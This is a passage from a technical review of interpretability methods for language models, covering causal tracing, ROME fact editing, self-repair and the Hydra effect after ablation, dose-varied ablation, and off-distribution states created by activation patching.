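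A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a high score does not show which layer added the information that matters. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately, several neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. In another experiment, they restored an early state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they matter because later MLPs process them.

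From these results, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

Tracing measures activations, but a model stores its facts in weights. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to connect the two. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table that maps a key vector k, which identifies the subject, to a value vector v, which holds facts about that subject.

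To move the Space Needle to Paris, they run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the MLP's internal activations at the last subject token. This gives the key k\*. They then use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. Finally, they change the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, estimated from keys in Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other facts small.

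On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after editing with ROME. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was 99.6 per cent, so getting the model to give the new answer is not hard. Meng and colleagues put more weight on ROME's ability to make edits that carried over to rephrased prompts without affecting other subjects.

### Changing the noise, the metric and the window

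In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing experiment and varied three of its settings. They first replaced the noise with a different subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 such pairs in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they used a different subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a different subject.

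Part of the gap may come from what the two methods remove. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so swapping them leaves much of the information about the subject in place and less to restore. But noise can also damage mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After the names are swapped, they attend to the other name, as they should. After noise is added, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, brought back the whole logit difference after a swap but only 49 per cent of it after noise.

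Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, but they do not dismiss the results from noise as illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did.

They next compared probability with the logit difference. To measure how concentrated the effect was at the end of the subject, they summed the effects at the last subject token over all layers and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

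| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The original settings use noise and probability, and under them the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. When the logit difference replaces probability, the middle tokens have a larger total effect. So the claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token depends partly on the metric.

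The third setting was the number of layers restored at once. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers jointly with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. In the original settings, the peak effect from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

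The shape of the probability curve can produce such a gap. Adding 2 to a logit difference of −4 raises the probability by only 10 points. If two layers each add 2, restoring both raises it by 48 points, although the separate gains add up to only 20. This can't be the whole explanation, because joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher even when the effect was measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that restoring a window also keeps corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it, or that several layers together perform a step that none can perform alone. A peak from a window of ten layers is therefore evidence about the ten layers together, not about the middle one.

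### Tracing with an optimal constant

Li and Janson corrupted the subject differently, replacing its token vectors with a constant fitted so that the run with the restored component came as close as possible to the original. On their test prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6 per cent. Noise lowered this to 12.3 per cent and the constant to 8.7 per cent, so the noise had not removed all the usable information.

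The resulting map has fewer important components, with larger effects. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. At the subject's tokens, restoring windows of nine attention layers had small positive effects almost everywhere from layer 0 to layer 30 with noise, but with the constant the effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

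Some effects were large enough to see without a window. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8 per cent on their own, while the layers between them recovered much less. A window centred on layer 32 would have hidden this pattern.

Fitting the constant to help the restored component could inflate the scores, but the low scores for layers 15 to 23 show that it does not inflate all of them. The sharper map is easier to investigate further, but it is harder to tell whether it is also more accurate, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL stores these facts.

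### Does editing work best where tracing points?

Editing seemed to offer an independent check on tracing, because if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset Meng's team had built to test edits. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit the model. For some, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3, and for others in layers 16 to 20. Editing within layers 4 to 9 still worked for these facts.

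Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and recorded two numbers for each layer. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five MLP layers centred there. The rewrite score was

(q(after) − q(before)) / (1 − q(before)),

where q is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

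At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The team also used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

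These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The difference between the last layer and all the others presumably accounts for most of the variance that the layer explains.

The team's further experiments are more convincing because they left more to explain. They added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also varied the goal of the edit:

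- Error injection makes the model give a false answer, as in the original test.
- Tracing reversal makes it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true answer.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent. Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the edit has the same noisy input and the same target as the tracing experiment. Even there, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when the team located facts by zeroing activations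 instead of restoring them.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that the tracing map is wrong. It is certainly unstable for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. If the model stores this fact in one place, at least two of these layers are wrong.

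The broader pattern is much more stable. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found the same early and late sites in every language model it tested. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They compared tracing with two other methods, one that multiplied activations by gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero. Both methods' layer rankings correlated with tracing's at 0.90 to 0.98. Neither method adds noise to the subject, so noise alone cannot have produced the early site.

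Still, causal tracing may miss components that matter for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B by freezing attention layers in their corrupted state during tracing, much as Meng's team had done. This reduced the tracing effect by only 8 per cent, whereas freezing the MLPs reduced it by 84 per cent. But blocking early attention layers outright made the model give far fewer suitable answers, which suggests that attention plays a large part in recall, even though a researcher relying on the first test would have dismissed it.

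A second explanation is that editing is too powerful to be a good test. ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model give the new answer. If the search succeeds, we learn only that the chosen layer can influence the output, which is true of nearly every layer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested whether successful edits show where a behavior is located. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at those heads. The same procedure at random heads often had no noticeable effect, which made the selected heads look special. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They also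 tried 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that were equally effective, none of which had scored well with the probes. These edits changed activations and concerned truthfulness, not single facts, but in fact editing too, a successful edit at one location is little evidence of localization unless edits elsewhere fail.

Hase and colleagues favour a third explanation, that tracing measures where the model's states carry information about the answer, while editing measures where a change can redirect the answer. These locations can differ because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that ends up shifting the difference by 12 in the other direction will outweigh them, even though the original fact is still in the later layers. On this view, tracing can correctly locate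 the information without helping to choose where to edit.

The third explanation seems the best, though the other two are partly right. It explains why edits far from the traced layers succeed, and it fits Meng's own conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. It also allows some of the original findings to stand. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

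### The test on newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, offer a reason why tracing individual facts helps so little. In GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, they edited each fact at every layer to find its best one, then compared the results with those from editing all facts at one fixed layer. On CounterFact in LLaMA2-7B, the best fixed layer had a success rate of 99.95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when each fact was edited at its own best layer. If one layer works for nearly every fact, tracing each fact separately can do little to improve the choice of layer.

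The fixed layer did worst on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. In Gemma3-12B, the success rate was 93.0 per cent with the best layer for each fact, 85.4 per cent with the best fixed layer, and only 68.2 per cent with the layer chosen by tracing. So tracing can also lead to a poor choice of layer for the dataset as a whole.

Datta and colleagues propose using gradients to choose the layer instead. For each layer, they take the inner product of two loss gradients, one for the old answer and one for the new. They want a layer that matters to both answers, which is closer to what an editor needs to know. In GPT-2 XL, their method improved the overall editing score by a modest 1.9 per cent on average compared with tracing, though tracing did better in one combination of dataset and editing method. Tracing also did better than choosing layers at random.

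Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through their two masked models and compared tracing effects with editing success. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase's, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts. Tracing can identify a good region for editing the average fact without predicting which facts will be easier to edit there. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them directly, and settled on layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3-8B and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B.

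Recent work still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the seven consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect, which are layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma3. On its more demanding test of how well edits generalise, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, the last three layers scored 70.9, and layers chosen separately for each input scored 76.3. Tracing thus gives a reasonable first guess at which layers to edit for a whole model, but trying the edits directly is more reliable.

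### Overwriting a fact and erasing it

All these tests evaluate an edit mainly by the model's output afterwards. An edit can change the answer while leaving the old fact in the weights, so checking whether the old fact is gone might be a better test of where it was stored.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models could still pick the old answers. They also retrained each edited model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits at the locations found by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the MLPs that look up the facts were more robust.

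For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues identified these lookup layers by training probes to predict the athlete's sport and finding where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They argue that methods based on the output tend to select the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those components blocks one route to the fact, but the model may still retrieve it when asked another kind of question.

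Even this test relies on the model's behaviour to infer the location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) instead trained models in which they knew the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, and let training on that group's details change only those weights.

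They then applied current methods for making a model forget information. The models stopped giving the details, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details much more thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

Where a fact is stored therefore matters for erasing it, even if it hardly matters for overwriting an answer. Hase's fact-erasure experiment could not have shown this, because it measured only how far the probability of the true answer fell. But Boglioni and colleagues forced each fact into a small set of weights. Ordinary training does not limit where a fact is stored, and a model may spread it so widely that no small set of weights contains it.

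## Components that compensate when another is removed

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the component may contribute little, or later components may have made up for its loss. The ablation score is low either way. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a well-known case of compensation, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. When the three name movers were removed, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

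Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Some of it may come from components that normally counteract the removed one and stop when it is gone, rather than from the network responding to damage. Whether a low ablation score is misleading depends on which is happening.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in two ways. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

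They measured the direct effect of an attention or MLP layer by converting its output at the last token directly into logits with the model's output matrix and taking the logit of the model's top answer. For the second measure, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts and recorded how much the top answer's logit changed.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the output than the layer's measured direct contribution. The effect should have been larger, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

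To find out why, the team ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in compensation, and nearly all of the response came from MLPs.

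DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be why it compensates for missing parts. Wang's team had suspected that dropout makes networks tolerate such losses.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two kinds of compensation. A component normally outputs x = u, and the final output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels x, so y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is ablated, the later component replaces x, so y is u either way. The ablation effect is therefore zero in both cases, which matches x's net contribution in the first case but not in the second, where the intact x supplies the whole output.

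### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it brings this to about zero. Without compensation, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

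In an experiment that ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, removing a head often changed the logit less than the head's direct effect implied. This compensation, called self-repair, varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

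Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although in this model no attention head or MLP comes after them. The only thing left to respond is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the stream, the scale falls to S′ and everything still in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

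A small change in scale is enough. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Normalisation alone would then account for nearly all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but treat this figure as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the scale fell on 91 per cent with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

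Some of the remaining repair came from neurons that oppose the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, and the formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described the same effect in attention heads in GPT-2 small. The negative name movers respond to names that the name movers have copied, so without the name movers they attend to the correct name less and suppress it less.

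A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that compensated most varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Because of this variation and the several mechanisms involved, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

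They also suggested, more speculatively, that backup heads may arise because many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started moving names. On this account, the backups would be standing in for the removed heads rather than cancelling. It can't apply to every head, though, because the model did not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

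### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu replied that self-repair does have a single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to help after an ablation were opposing the removed component all along. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the model with and without the component, so they varied the strength of the component's signal in steps.

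In their task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The activation at dose λ is

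a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which gives no indication of whether the statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, as in ordinary activation patching.

Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. If the average over the dataset is 2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which moves the neuron 1.5 times as far as swapping in the partner's value would. Resample ablation inserts a value near 3 or near 1, depending on the source prompt, so it either does almost nothing or performs a full swap.

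The dose also varies between prompts. For a pair with activations of 2.3 and 2.1, inserting the same average of 2 gives a dose of −2 instead of 0. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. An average ablation score therefore combines results from very different doses that the researcher did not choose.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other neurons and directions supported the correct verdict. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

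E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A direction with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay.

One neuron in Gemma has an own term of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. According to the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 when the core is at its midpoint, and raises it by 0.40 after a full swap. Someone who compared only the intact model with the midpoint would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call that compensation, although the neuron responds to the core in the same way throughout.

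### Telling opposition from switching on

Two components can change by the same amount between the intact model and a full swap but respond differently to the doses in between. In this invented example, one is a counterweight with γ = −0.5, and the other switches on only after the dose passes zero.

| Dose λ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
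| Component that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both contributions rise by 1 from the first column to the last, but they differ at the intermediate doses because the counterweight's contribution starts to change as soon as the core's signal weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to 81 directions that the core could influence, using doses of +1, 0 and −1. They found 68 slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 belonged to counterweights and 16 to relays. They had chosen directions whose weights promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different for other directions in these models. They then tested the lines on half doses, which they had left out of the fit. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in the half-dose results, depending on the model, and the median error was 9 per cent of a direction's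 range.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. A line fitted to the second row of the table at the same three doses misses the half doses by about 8 per cent of the range and explains 89 per cent of the variation, even though that component switches on. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the half doses test only whether the response is smooth. A quadratic curve through the three fitted doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error.

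Individual directions give better evidence. The paper presents four in detail, one per model. The largest error for each was between 1.4 and 7.2 per cent of its range, and below 2.5 per cent for three of them. All four also opposed the correct verdict before anyone changed the core, whereas a dormant backup would have started near zero. Summed over a true statement and its false partner, this opposition ranged from 0.10 logits in Llama to 5.7 in Qwen.

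Consistent with this, directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment exists before any ablation, but it does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates with a direction's effect in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda found. One likely reason is that deleting a head often shortens the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's value need not.

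The paper also tests the law on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, varying the dose of two of the three name movers. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Two heads barely responded. The tenth, head 10 in layer 11, followed a curve, which became a line when the team also controlled head 7 in layer 10. This evidence is fragile, because leaving the intact run out of the fit disqualifies two reachable heads and makes one unreachable head seem to respond.

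A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. This is also true of a backup that comes in gradually, so a negative slope doesn't always indicate opposition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured two of the seven heads with and without the name movers. Without them, the effect of head 2 in layer 11 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, as one would expect of a counterweight. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from +0.05 to +0.31. Because its effect was already slightly positive, "backup" describes it at least as well as "counterweight".

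Ahmad and colleagues tested their law only on true-or-false verdicts at one answer position and on the IOI test. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, the range spanned by the two natural activations, because the response levels off beyond it. They say their findings don't rule out a component that has no measurable link to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. One such component would be a counterexample to a purely standing account of self-repair.

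### How much of the repair is released opposition?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on the IOI task into parts. They write

H = D − R − B − N,

where H is the fall in the logit difference and D the direct contribution that the ablation removes. R is the opposition released by heads known to suppress copied names, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important heads that retrieve the name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation.

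So standing opposition accounts for at least a third of the repair in this case. The share could be larger, because B may include opposing neurons that reduce their opposition as well as backups that become more active. The heads and MLPs in B also have opposing effects, and the net figure doesn't show how much of those effects cancel out.

Larger models compensated less. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and ended about 0.05 above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. The smaller model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it can recover much more when those heads subtract less. Ablation may therefore understate a retrieval head's direct contribution badly in a small model but only modestly in a large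 one.

Layers often oppose each other even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers partly reversed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion, much as Ahmad's law would predict. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing vector. GPT-2 self-repairs but did not show this reversal, so self-repair can occur without it.

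### What a single ablation score can tell us

The head in the earlier example has a direct effect of 0.5 but an ablation score of 0.2. If counterweights cancel 0.3 of its contribution in the intact model, the score fairly measures the head's net contribution, and there was nothing to repair. If backups supply the 0.3 only after the head is removed, the head was contributing 0.5 and the score understates its contribution. If the 0.3 comes from normalisation, it partly reflects how the replacement value changed the length of the residual stream, so another type of ablation might give a different score.

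Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to circuit research. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component matters, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair does not hide them. Repair is more likely to hide borderline components, and components on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. McGrath and colleagues add that ranking components by ablation scores does not fully reflect how the intact model works.

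Varying the strength of an intervention makes the resulting score easier to interpret, because the researcher knows how strong each intervention was and can see how later components respond. The method requires a matched prompt for every input and a core whose signal the researcher already understands. It also takes many more runs than a single ablation, and it misses any backup component that the researcher didn't measure.

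Ablating groups can find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with a chosen set of primary components present and once with that set removed, and rank candidates by how much the ablation effect grows when the set is removed. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight IOI backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

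But the researcher has to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The method also worked less well on mechanisms without documented backups. Its rankings agreed with a direct test of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

A group's ablation score depends on what else is ablated, just as a single head's does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated. Testing every combination would account for this dependence, but it is infeasible because 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

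An option that takes less compute is to ablate a component while stopping the others from compensating. Gupta and colleagues did this by holding the heads that respond to the ablation at their normal outputs at the answer position. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, so a negative number means the ablation increased it.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall, ordinary ablation | Fall, backups held | Fall, backups and suppressors held |
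|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, ordinary ablation makes the heads look useless or slightly harmful, but when both groups are held fixed, the fall is close to the heads' direct contribution. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fall with both groups held fixed is twice the direct contribution. Holding some heads fixed also changes the input to every later component, so the last column does not show the heads' importance with only the compensation removed.

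## Interventions that create activations the model never produces

Gupta and colleagues held some heads at their normal outputs while removing the heads they normally respond to, which put the network in a state no prompt would produce. Most interventions similarly create off-distribution activations, which are internal states unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs. How the network responds to such a state may have little to do with how it reaches its usual answers.

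### The older problem of shuffled inputs

Statisticians ran into this problem with the inputs of predictive models. A common way to measure an input variable's importance is to shuffle its values across a dataset and record how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this can be highly misleading when inputs are correlated, because shuffling creates combinations that never occurred in the training data. If a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The model's predictions for these records depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

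In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of them were strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above an input with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, the ranking was correct, because changing one input of a linear model has the same effect everywhere. Similarly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction part of a patching effect inside a neural network is negligible when the model is nearly linear between the clean and patched activations.

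A second simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁. The random forest learned to ignore x₂ where it had enough data, but its predictions depended on both inputs where one was high and the other low, because it had little data there. Shuffling x₂ created many such points, so x₂ looked important. Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing an input's new values from those that are plausible given the other inputs or retraining the model without that input.

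*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends testing a model on impossible data when the question is how that model behaves. Staying within the data can give credit to an input the model never uses, if that input correlates with one it does use. In the second simulation, the forest's predictions did depend on x₂ at the unusual points, so the score described the forest correctly even though it misrepresented the relationship in the data.

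The warning matters to interpretability researchers, even though they study the model itself, because they usually want to know how it computes its answers on ordinary inputs. A response that appears only with activations the model never produces is not part of that computation. Retraining without the component is rarely an option, since it would produce a different model.

### Mixing two natural states

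Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, apply the same reasoning to internal states. Suppose a state has two coordinates and every natural state lies on a circle of radius r around the origin. Two of these states are (r, 0) and (0, r). Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than any natural state. Patching the other way gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle.

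Patching can produce states outside a set of nearly any shape. Grant and colleagues prove that patching never leaves a set of states if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. The proof builds an arbitrary combination by patching in one coordinate at a time, so if no patch leaves the set, the combination must be in it. A convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, there is always some patch that leaves the set.

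The theorem guarantees only that some pair of states gives an off-distribution mixture. It doesn't establish how many pairs do, or how far their mixtures are from the distribution. Copying the entire state at one token avoids the problem at that token, but the states at the other tokens still come from a different prompt, and that combination may be just as unnatural.

### How far interventions move the states

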